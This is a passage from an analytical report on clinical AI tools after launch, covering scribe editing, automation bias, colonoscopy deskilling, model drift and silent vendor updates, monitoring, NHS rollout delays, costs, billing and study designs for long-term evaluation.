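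By the researchers' count, clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Automation bias could explain this gap, but inertia alone would also produce one. When the researchers reviewed the cases rated as major concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, while good advice usually requires a change, and most clinicians changed nothing. I therefore don't think the 58% measures credulity, although a second opinion that agrees with a mistake could well stop a clinician from reconsidering it.

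Too little trust in the tool may have been a bigger problem at Penda's clinics than too much. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept to a risky plan even though the tool had offered helpful guidance. In a parallel study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions didn't fit local conditions, such as when it recommended a drug they couldn't get.

None of this shows whether checking was getting better or worse, because the review pooled three months into a single cross-section and clinicians had already had the tool since February. The 58% could have been rising from 40% or falling from 80%. Splitting the results by month wouldn't help much, because each month would have only about 38 harmful responses. The share that clinicians followed would have to change by roughly 22 percentage points between July and September before chance became an unlikely explanation.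 Agweyu and colleagues call the study a snapshot that may miss long-term trends.

### What clinicians change in a draft

Checking is easier to study with AI scribes, because a hospital can keep both the draft and the signed note. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, classified 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of these edits, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, with some edits counted in several categories. Changes of style were much rarer. One draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump", which the clinician corrected to 500 mg. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the percentages can't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

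Clinicians also cut a lot of text. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of draft and signed notes, also from Irvine. The signed versions contained 28% fewer everyday terms and 29% fewer clinical terms. The number of words changed is therefore a poor measure of how carefully clinicians check drafts, because deleting an irrelevant anecdote can change many more words than correcting a dose.

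Some important edits are even smaller. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked at words that express uncertainty in 62,811 note sections. Where clinicians reworded a passage, they introduced such words in 4,803 sections that had none and removed them entirely from 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" for "possibly". If clinicians stopped making this kind of edit, the total number of words they change would barely fall, but their notes would present more guesses as settled diagnoses.

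Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into 175 moderate editors, 28 heavy editors and four whose sections showed no change in the terms the researchers counted. A random sample of 25 of these clinicians, the size of the Groningen discharge pilot, would have a 60% chance of including none of those four. At Davis, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

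Some of this variation comes from differences in the notes clinicians write. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes involve complex reasoning and face closer legal and billing scrutiny reported putting more effort into corrections. Clinicians often edited heavily or used the scribe only for the sections they trusted.

An unedited note is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that nobody read it. At Davis, 143 of the 960 notes with data on edits (14.9%) went out unedited. The physicians there found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have signed many drafts unchanged.

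### When editing declines

The longest record of editing comes from a six-hospital American network that gave Abridge's scribe to 1,868 physicians. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) report that physicians left about 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unedited from May 2024 to November 2025. In the raw figures, this share hardly changed over the period.

Unlike the raw average, the study's statistical model shows the unedited share rising with use. Compared with a physician's first month, the share was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve. The model adjusts for fixed differences between physicians and for the calendar month, so it could in principle detect a trend that the arrival of new users obscures in the raw average.

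I would be cautious about the 10.8 points, though. The same model gives a rise of 30.5 points for primary care physicians, but their raw share was already 80% to 85% soon after they got the scribe, so a rise that large would take it past 100%. The model probably includes months before physicians had the scribe, when the share counted as zero. It uses exactly as many observations as the team's before-and-after analysis, which does include those months. If so, part of the apparent decline in editing only reflects physicians starting to use the tool. The safest conclusion is that physicians didn't edit more as they gained experience, and may have edited somewhat less.

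Aslim and colleagues interpret the rise as physicians learning to work with the scribe. This is possible, since physicians may learn to speak more clearly for the recording. But the drafts may also have improved because the supplier updates its models, or physicians may have stopped reading them closely. The researchers didn't check the notes for accuracy, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

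The edit rate alone is not enough. For example, suppose that 60 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error in the first month, and clinicians correct 48 of them. By the tenth month, they correct only 24.

| Period and explanation | Drafts with a serious error | Corrected before signing | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60 | 48 (80%) | 12 |
| Tenth month, better drafts | 30 | 24 (80%) | 6 |
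| Tenth month, weaker checking | 60 | 24 (40%) | 36 |
| Tenth month, both | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 |

If the number of corrections halves, the tool may be making half as many errors, which would also halve the errors left in signed notes. Or clinicians may be catching half as many of the same errors, which could triple the number left in the notes. If the tool improves while checking declines, corrections can halve and the signed notes can still get worse.

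An independent audit can distinguish these cases. Reviewers who didn't write the notes take a random sample of visits, listen to the recordings, and look for errors in both the draft and the signed version. The errors in the drafts show how accurate the tool is, and the share that clinicians corrected shows how well they checked. If the reviewers look only at signed notes, they can tell whether the notes have become less safe but not why. Hiding the month of each visit from the reviewers would also keep any expectation of a decline from biasing their findings.

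The ratings at Davis can't show whether physicians keep checking notes carefully over the long term, because they rely on those same physicians to report the errors. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of notes that physicians leave unedited or edit heavily. This is an easy way to decide where to audit, but a hospital has to plan the audit early. The network that Aslim's team studied deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days, so nobody there could find out in the tenth month how well physicians had checked notes in the first.

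### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Clinicians who rely on a tool for long enough may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

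The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

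This was a retrospective before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weaknesses as scribe pilots with that design. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for both didn't remove the effect (odds ratio 0.69). Other differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so the researchers could adjust only partly for differences in who was examined. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against attributing the fall to AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

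The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare in this sample for the result to be very reassuring.

If the effect is real, I doubt that doctors with decades of practice lost the ability to spot adenomas in three months. It seems more likely that they got used to waiting for the software to mark something and searched less actively. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance may be part of the cause. The magazine compared it to aviation, where there is earlier evidence of over-reliance on automation.

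A Norwegian trial has since tested the same question with a longer follow-up and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

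| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For experienced doctors, the interval around the odds ratio (0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also gave these doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. The two studies used different software and outcomes, and the Polish doctors switched between assisted and unassisted days. Another editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes results from a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. The evidence that colonoscopy software erodes skill is weaker than it looked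 in 2025.

The case for loss of skill from language models is weaker still, because it rests mostly on analogy. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of how clinicians perform without AI after using it, the Polish one. A scribe also takes over a different kind of work, since it writes up a consultation that the clinician still conducts. A hospital could test for an effect by withdrawing the tool for a few weeks and having reviewers compare the notes clinicians then write with those from before the launch. Stanford may have had a chance to do this when it switched off its discharge tool in April 2026.

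A separate worry is that trainees may never acquire the skill. To write a discharge summary, a junior doctor has to decide what mattered during the hospital stay. Most users in the Groningen pilot were residents, and nine weeks is too short to find out whether correcting drafts teaches the same judgement. The nearest comparison is with the less experienced Norwegian doctors. They found more polyps while the software was on, but after adjustment they were no better without it than they had been at the start. If the same holds for writing, a pilot could show residents producing better summaries with a language model even though they were learning nothing from it.

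### How one error can become several

An error that a clinician misses stays in the record, where other people and programs may read it. Suppose the physician at Davis had signed the draft that wrongly said the patient had diabetes. At the next visit, a colleague copies the medical history into a new note. A few months later, the patient is admitted to hospital, and a drafting tool includes diabetes in the discharge summary. When a doctor then asks a chart search tool whether the patient has diabetes, it finds three documents that seem to confirm the diagnosis independently, although all three repeat the same mistake.

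Researchers have documented parts of this chain. The Davis ratings show that drafts contain false diagnoses, and the Penda review found harmful advice in final records. According to Aslim and colleagues, Abridge's scribe drafts new notes from earlier notes and existing diagnoses as well as the conversation. At Irvine, Guo's team saw clinicians delete symptoms that had no support in the current visit and seemed to have been carried into the new draft from earlier records.

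The complete chain is plausible, but none of the scribe studies above followed an accepted error into later notes or showed a model retrieving it as evidence. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) describes how time pressure can let transcription errors through and how copying can then spread them, but gives no example of this happening. Scribes might even reduce the spread of errors through copying. In the emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, AI-assisted notes were much less likely to contain copied text, presumably because a clinician with a fresh draft has less reason to paste in an old note.

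A short pilot is unlikely to show whether errors in signed notes recur in later records, because many patients won't return before it ends. A patient who attends every six months would not have a second visit during a nine-week pilot. After a year, a hospital could check whether the errors its audit found in signed notes reappear in the same patients' later records.

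## What changes in the software and the hospital after launch?

A hospital that audits its AI scribe a year after launch may be auditing a different tool from the one it piloted, because the supplier may have replaced the model inside it. The hospital may also have new note templates, new staff and a different mix of patients. Most of these things stay the same during a pilot of a few weeks.

### Seven sources of drift

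Drift is a change in a tool's performance because something around it or inside it has changed. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The local population ages, so records get longer | Nobody |
| Clinical practice | A new guideline replaces last year's standard treatment | Professional bodies |
| Note language | A department adopts a template that puts the plan before the history | Clinicians |
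| Data feeds | A renamed blood test no longer reaches the tool | The laboratory or IT department |
| Prompt | The tool's built-in instructions now ask for shorter drafts | The tool's developer |
| Retrieved documents | The antibiotic policy disappears from the library that the tool searches | Whoever maintains the library |
| Underlying model | A new version replaces the one in the pilot | The model's supplier |

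*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, distinguishes suppliers' updates from local changes because the two may need different monitoring. An update can change every draft in the hospital overnight, but a local change may affect only one ward or build up over a year.

Researchers have measured slow decline in older prediction models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the true rates.

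A model's risk estimates can become too low simply because a disease becomes more common. Suppose a model was trained when 10% of patients had sepsis, and it gives one patient a 30% risk. If 20% of patients now have sepsis and nothing else has changed, every patient's odds are 2.25 times as high, and this patient's true risk is about 49%. The ranking of patients hasn't changed, so the AUROC stays the same. But if the hospital sends a doctor only to patients who score above 40%, this patient won't be seen, even though their true risk is above that threshold.

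Such decline is often too slow for a pilot to detect. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models predicting death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year before they needed retraining.

Language models may not decline in the same way. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that hospitals can't assume a steady decline, because these models weren't trained for one task in one population. That seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because they also expect the models to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict.

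Language models are also vulnerable to changes in the hospital's own records. According to *A roadmap for medical large language models*, a change in note structure, coding practice or workflow can make a model's summaries less useful. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, report that the US Department of Veterans Affairs lets more than 50,000 clinicians at 130 separate installations create their own document titles, so the number of titles keeps growing. A tool that finds discharge letters by their title would miss any letter with a new title.

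Missing documents are hard to notice because the tool still produces a fluent answer. Felix Busch, who studies radiology AI in Munich, told Arnett, editor of the trade magazine 24×7, that "retrieval can fail silently". The model may then fill the gap from its general training, and its answer can look much like one based on the hospital's current policy.

### How the model can change while the hospital's code stays the same

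A hospital that uses a hosted model runs only a small part of the system. Its program sends the supplier's computers the name of a model, a set of instructions and the patient's notes, and gets text back. The name may refer to one dated version or to whichever version the supplier currently offers. In the second case, the supplier can replace the model without any change to the hospital's code. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in behaviour caused by updates that the provider doesn't announce.

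Suppose a hospital's discharge-summary tool works this way, and the supplier switches overnight to a new version that writes more concisely. The tool sends the same instructions as before and every request succeeds, so the error log is empty. The old version listed all pending test results, but the new one leaves some out, including a biopsy. The ward doctor has read 200 drafts in which the list was complete and has stopped checking it against the record, so she signs the letter, and the family doctor who receives it has no reason to ask about a biopsy.

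The doctor's checking habits were reasonable for the old version. Over months of using a tool, people learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make some of that knowledge false without their realizing it.

Another company often stands between the hospital and the model. In Groningen, for example, news of a change would have had to reach the doctors through the EHR supplier. Kellogg and colleagues note that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

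Busch suggests asking vendors whether the hospital can stay on one model version, whether they announce updates, and whether it can test or reverse a change. The Brussels hospital Saint-Luc tries new model versions with selected clinicians first. Staying on one version gives a hospital time for such tests, but it can't delay a change indefinitely, because suppliers eventually retire old versions and an old model's medical knowledge goes out of date. Hosting an open model itself, as *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests, gives the hospital more control, but its own staff then have to do the supplier's maintenance.

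### Measured changes in medical answers

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, so 16 of 36 answers changed. Some new answers were closer to the guidelines and others further away. In a study that Guan and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of questions from a radiology training exam when researchers repeated them several months later.

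Updates probably account for some of these changes, but language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day. If GPT-4 had changed 20% of its answers within an hour (an invented figure), a change of 25.5% over several months would be weak evidence of drift. To isolate the effect of an update, researchers need to ask every question several times both before and after it.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a study outside medicine, reports running the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect was large in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model's address were unchanged, and concluded that the supplier must have updated the model without announcing it. Chance can't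 explain the difference, but a technical fault could also produce exactly zero every time, for example if a program had stopped reading the model's replies correctly. If the researchers are right, even a dated version of a model can change.

Known version changes can be large too. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time. Those versions are long out of date, but two studies of "GPT-4" could have tested quite different tools.

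Newer models are usually better on average. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, later releases generally scored higher, but models released in the same period varied so much that the researchers advise against relying on the release date. They recommend that hospitals fix the version they use and test again before each upgrade. Most updates will probably help with most tasks, but a hospital should still check the few where an error would do the most harm.

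All these studies used test questions or stored reports. None measured how an update affected the notes that clinicians signed, so we don't know how many of the changes clinicians would have corrected.

### Ninety days with a live data feed

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent evaluation at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which tested how well a prediction model works on live data from 7 January to 7 April 2026. The model estimates whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate critically, for example by having a cardiac arrest or needing an unplanned breathing tube. P-WIN, which is not a language model, combines 550 items from the EHR, mostly medicines, laboratory results and nurses' measurements, and recalculates each child's risk every 30 minutes.

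During those 90 days, 62 of the 1,005 patients had 99 critical events between them. P-WIN gave an alert between one and 24 hours before 73% of the events. The hospital's existing automated tool did so for 39%, and the staff's twice-daily safety meetings for 23%. But only 4% of P-WIN's alerts came before an event, so staff would have had to respond to about 25 alerts for each correct one.

The model was trained on patients treated between 2014 and 2020, so it performed well given the age of its data. In an earlier test on records from 2021 and 2022, it had detected 80% of events with almost the same number of alerts per patient. The fall from 80% to 73% might be drift, but it could also be chance, because the 95% interval for the newer figure (64% to 81%) includes the earlier one. Even with 99 events in each quarter, the detection rate would have to fall by about 12 percentage points before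 chance became an unlikely explanation.

The data feed was less dependable than the model. Requests for data from the EHR sometimes failed, and P-WIN then used the most recent saved data, if there were any. This is a sensible way to keep the scores coming, but if a child's blood pressure drops after the last successful request, the score still reflects the earlier, healthier reading. Tweedy and colleagues say that the hospital should fix these failures before clinicians start using the alerts. A retrospective test would not have revealed them, because old records are already complete.

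A simpler model might be easier to maintain. A version of P-WIN with only 12 inputs caught 69% of events, which was not significantly different from the full model's share. This version has far fewer data feeds that can break, although each one matters more to its predictions.

Tweedy's team also point out that a longer deployment might reveal further seasonal effects. Their test ran from midwinter to early spring, and a children's intensive care unit generally sees more respiratory infections in January than in July.

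### Monitoring tools or monitoring skills

Hospitals have traditionally monitored each AI tool separately. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tools that use the same model by the skill they depend on, such as summarising or translating. They imagine a hospital that uses separate tools to summarise hospital stays, consultations and discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long, and it fixes all three tools by shortening the input.

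An invented example shows why combining reports helps. Suppose three tools each normally get four reports of omissions a month, and after an update each gets seven. A tool with no new problem would get seven or more about one month in nine, so nobody monitoring a single tool would be alarmed. Together the tools get 21 reports instead of the usual 12, and a total that high would occur by chance only about one month in 86.

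Combining reports can also hide a problem. Suppose a broken data feed raises one tool's monthly reports from four to ten, while the other two stay at four. Chance alone would produce ten or more reports for that tool in about one month in 120, but it would produce a combined total of 18 or more in about one month in 16. A hospital with several language-model tools therefore needs to monitor them both separately and together. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own checks. Their proposal is also untested, and a hospital that buys its tools from three suppliers may not know which ones share a model.

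Stanford uses several methods to monitor ChatEHR, the assistant it built into its EHR. ChatEHR also runs seven automations, which are fixed tasks such as finding patients who could move to another unit. For new automations, Shah and colleagues keep a set of patient records with clinician-approved answers and retest the automation on them whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. They also periodically re-extract some of these patients' data and compare it with the saved version. Together, these checks help to distinguish two causes of drift. If the saved data now produce worse answers, the model has probably changed. If the newly extracted data differ from the saved data, the feed or the records have changed.

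Fixed tests work less well for ChatEHR's chat window, where users can ask anything, so the team checks a sample of real conversations instead. During the July 2025 pilot, summaries contained an average of 2.49 claims that the patient's record contradicted or didn't support. In the first three months of general use, the average was 2.33. Accuracy therefore changed little as the group grew from about 150 pilot users to 1,075 trained users. At that rate, clinicians still need to check what they read, and three months is too short to include many model changes.

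### The NHS chest-imaging rollout

Organisational problems can delay a tool long before drift becomes an issue. In 2023, NHS England gave £21 million to 66 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, to introduce AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts bought the tools through 12 regional networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) examines ten of these networks through interviews, meetings and documents.

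The plan was to agree contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. Of the three networks that the researchers followed most closely, one signed in March 2024, one in May and one in September. Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports contracting delays of four to ten months. The first hospitals began using the tools in May 2024. By November 2024, a year after the contracts were due, 24 of the 66 trusts were using them. By June 2025, 43 were using them, and the other 23, about a third, still had no working tool.

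All the suppliers had already met national requirements, including those for data protection and cyber security. The delays came mostly from procurement and from preparing each trust. Losing bidders asked for explanations, and some brought legal challenges. Trusts used different imaging systems, so engineers often had to repeat the integration at each trust. Safety and data-protection reviews also differed, and many trusts refused to process forms that didn't follow their template. Some review committees met rarely, so projects had to wait for the next meeting.

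A pilot at one hospital includes this work only once, and sometimes avoids it by using a temporary set-up. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* says that 90% of AI tools are stuck in pilots because each trust relies on temporary IT, and that even after one trust has found a tool effective, others must test it from scratch. The government was announcing a new shared platform, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but Ramsay's findings are consistent with this account.

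A working tool may still not help patients. The London hospital trust UCLH (2026), which led a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, reports that using AI to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue did not shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. Radiologists reported on the X-rays faster, but the rest of the path to diagnosis did not change. The tool would have looked successful in a pilot that measured only reporting time.

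The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says AI for chest X-rays is available in half of England's trusts, and announces £20 million to extend it to all of them by 2029. Roughly the same share of trusts received funding in 2023, so most of the late trusts have presumably started using the tools by now, unless the government is counting every trust that was funded.

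### Who keeps the tool running

Training doesn't end at launch, because staff keep changing. Eight of the NHS networks planned to train a few "super users", who would then teach their colleagues. At one trust, staff didn't have individual access to the imaging system, so the trust couldn't restrict the tool to trained people and decided to keep a formal training log. It recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

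A clinical AI tool depends partly on what particular people know. Six networks stressed the value of clinical champions, senior clinicians who understood the AI and could get it through local reviews. Trusts with dedicated project managers progressed more easily. A champion who changes jobs takes this knowledge with them, and no one may then be responsible for the next model update or safety review. The NHS researchers couldn't study this in their first phase because so few trusts had started using the tools.

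The second phase of Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) found that people often managed these projects on top of their normal work. Trusts also drew in IT specialists, data managers and even clinicians, some of whom left their regular duties entirely. Their inexperience with such projects sometimes delayed the launch. Recorded costs were modest for a radiology department, but trusts had reconstructed them afterwards, with notable gaps. Many trusts also lacked the data to monitor the tool's effects. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

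Help-desk work is easy to leave out of a budget. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues run an online channel for questions and outages, a library of prompts, group practice sessions and one-to-one support. Boston Children's Hospital wrote roughly 450 prompts for staff to copy. The hospital is now starting to adopt a commercial OpenAI product alongside its internal chatbot, partly because it expects a partnership to use its resources better in the long term.

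Responsibility for errors is often unclear. If a drafting tool starts leaving out allergies, responsibility could lie with the clinician who signed the note, the hospital that wrote the instructions, the EHR supplier that chose the model or another company that updated it. Boston Children's holds the clinician responsible for any care decision. That rule covers individual patients but doesn't settle who should investigate why the drafts got worse, or who can switch the tool off. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance who must diagnose such problems. They also warn that a tool is hard to withdraw if staff have lost the skill it replaced, so they want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI. In the NHS programme, senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training didn't answer their question.

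### ChatEHR's costs and savings

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, more than two years after its first experiments. The hospital had set up a process in 2023 to rate the risk of AI tools, assess them and monitor them. The team had to present its pilot results to hospital leaders before they approved the wider launch.

Shah and colleagues estimate savings of $6 million in the first year, a figure that combines lower costs, saved staff time and extra revenue. They built and run the tool, and the hospital's finance department designed the method for valuing the automations, so nobody outside Stanford has made this estimate.

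The estimated value of the chat window depends heavily on how much time each question is assumed to save. About 100 people use it each day and ask about three questions each. The team assumes, without a measurement, that each question saves ten minutes of searching, which comes to 50 hours a day. At $120 an hour, that is worth about $2.2 million a year. If each question saved three minutes, the largest saving per summary in the time logs from Stanford's discharge pilot, the value would be about $660,000 a year.

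Saving time doesn't necessarily save money either. One automation spares case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or four hours of work, but Shah's team says that these hours don't translate directly into other work. The automation is worth much more for the revenue it generates by finding patients who can move to a unit for less serious cases. The team values the freed beds at $2.4 million a year or more, but a hospital with empty beds would gain little from the automation. Another automation, which finds patients suitable for hospice care, saves an estimated 6,570 hours a year, but the team had difficulty valuing it because Stanford has no dedicated hospice unit.

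The model behind ChatEHR's chat window costs about $1,500 a month, or 16 cents per question, not counting the staff who build, test and support the system. Five engineers at an invented $200,000 a year each would cost about 50 times as much as the model. A hospital with fewer specialists may therefore find ChatEHR hard to copy, even though it could easily afford the computing. Computing costs can also grow after launch, since most suppliers charge by the amount of text, as Patterson and colleagues point out. If a scribe makes notes longer, every tool that later reads those notes costs more to run.

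### Higher bills and insurers' responses

American insurers generally pay more for a visit if the note documents more complex problems or decisions. Coding intensity is how often a hospital bills at the higher levels. Advisory Board (2026), a research and consulting firm, explains that AI scribes can raise coding intensity by suggesting codes that physicians might have left out. Scribes may also give physicians time to see more patients. In a study at the University of California, San Francisco, physicians with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year.

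Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examines billing at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. At one of them, the share of new-patient visits billed at high intensity rose from 60.5% to 80.0%. Across all six, the increase ranged from 12 to 20 percentage points, according to a summary by the news site Skila AI.

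AI scribes are unlikely to explain all of the shift in coding intensity that ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports. The data it reports run from 2018 to 2024, and scribes based on language models spread only towards the end of that period. The rules for choosing a visit's billing level also changed in 2021. Like a before-and-after pilot, the comparison can't separate the tool's effect from other changes, and it covers a much longer period in which more could change.

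Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, links about $2.3 billion of extra spending to more aggressive billing with AI, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, such as an ageing population. Both organisations represent parties to the payments. But Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025. They disagree mainly about why it rose and whether the higher bills are justified.

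Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, told Healthcare Innovation that higher bills may reflect more accurate documentation. A fuller note justifies a higher charge if the doctor treats three problems but used to write down only two, but not if the scribe lists a problem that the patient only mentioned in passing. An auditor could tell the difference by comparing the note with the recording, but *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, warns that some tools don't keep recordings. GAO considers the overall effect on health spending uncertain.

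Some insurers have already responded. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, citing a policy paper, reports that since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many claims at the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. Other insurers could cut their rates for all doctors, including those who don't use a scribe. The American Hospital Association complains that hospitals must file burdensome appeals to get paid. These appeals create work for billing staff who never took part in a pilot.

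A pilot with 25 clinicians is too small to make insurers push back on higher billing codes, so any extra revenue during the pilot may not last. Suppose an AI scribe costs $2,000 per physician each year and brings in $3,000, half from additional visits and half from higher codes. The hospital gains $1,000 per physician. If insurers then refuse to pay for the higher codes, the hospital loses $500 per physician, even though the scribe works exactly as it did in the pilot.

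## Which study designs can test lasting use across hospitals?

Suppose a year after getting an AI scribe, the clinicians at a hospital spend 40 seconds less on each note. During that year, the supplier has replaced the model, new junior doctors have arrived and an insurer has changed its rules. To tell how much of the 40 seconds the scribe saved, the hospital would need to know how long notes would have taken by then without it. The best available estimate comes from similar clinicians who still don't have the tool. If the result is meant to apply elsewhere, these clinicians also have to come from a fair number of hospitals.

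### Five kinds of comparison

The simplest design is to randomise individual clinicians, so that some at a hospital get the tool and their colleagues don't. A software update or a bad flu season then affects both groups. The weakness of this design is that the tool's effects can spill over to clinicians who don't have it. A doctor without an AI scribe gains little from a colleague who has one, but clinicians who use decision support can learn things from it and pass them on. The two groups then become more alike, and the tool looks less useful than it is.

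A parallel cluster trial randomly assigns whole hospitals to use the tool or not. This tests the tool as a hospital would run it in practice, with training and a help desk for all staff. With only a few hospitals, though, chance can put the best-run ones in the same group.

In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals start without the tool and then receive it in random order. Managers tend to like this design because every hospital eventually gets the tool and the project team can launch it at a few sites at a time.

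Two other designs don't use randomisation. In a controlled interrupted time series, researchers track an outcome for many months before and after a tool's launch, project the earlier trend forward, and check the projection against a hospital that didn't launch the tool. Staggered difference-in-differences, which Rotenstein's team used for scribes at five health systems, suits a tool that hospitals or clinicians adopted at different times.

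| Design | Comparison | Main bias | Practical cost | Untreated group after a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Clinicians with the tool and colleagues without it | Spillover between colleagues | Low, but some colleagues must go without | Yes, if they agree to wait |
| Parallel cluster trial | Hospitals with the tool and hospitals without it | Chance differences between a few hospitals | High, because it needs many hospitals | Yes, if they agree to wait |
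| Stepped-wedge trial | Each hospital before and after its start, and hospitals still waiting | An effect that changes with time since the start | High, with data from every hospital in every period | No, the last group starts before the end |
| Controlled interrupted time series | The trend before and after launch, here and at a comparison hospital | Another change at the same time as the launch | Low, if old logs exist | Yes, if the comparison hospital holds off |
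| Staggered difference-in-differences | Change among adopters and among those yet to adopt | Adopters were already on a different path | Low, if old logs exist | Sometimes, but it shrinks |

The last column rules out many otherwise good studies. Even a perfectly randomised trial can't estimate the effect in month 12 if the control group got the tool in month 3. Non-randomised designs can use years of existing logs at little expense, but their comparison group becomes less comparable as a tool spreads. When nine hospitals in ten have an AI scribe, the tenth is probably short of money or run by people who dislike the idea, so its clinicians are a poor guide to what those at the other hospitals would have done without one.

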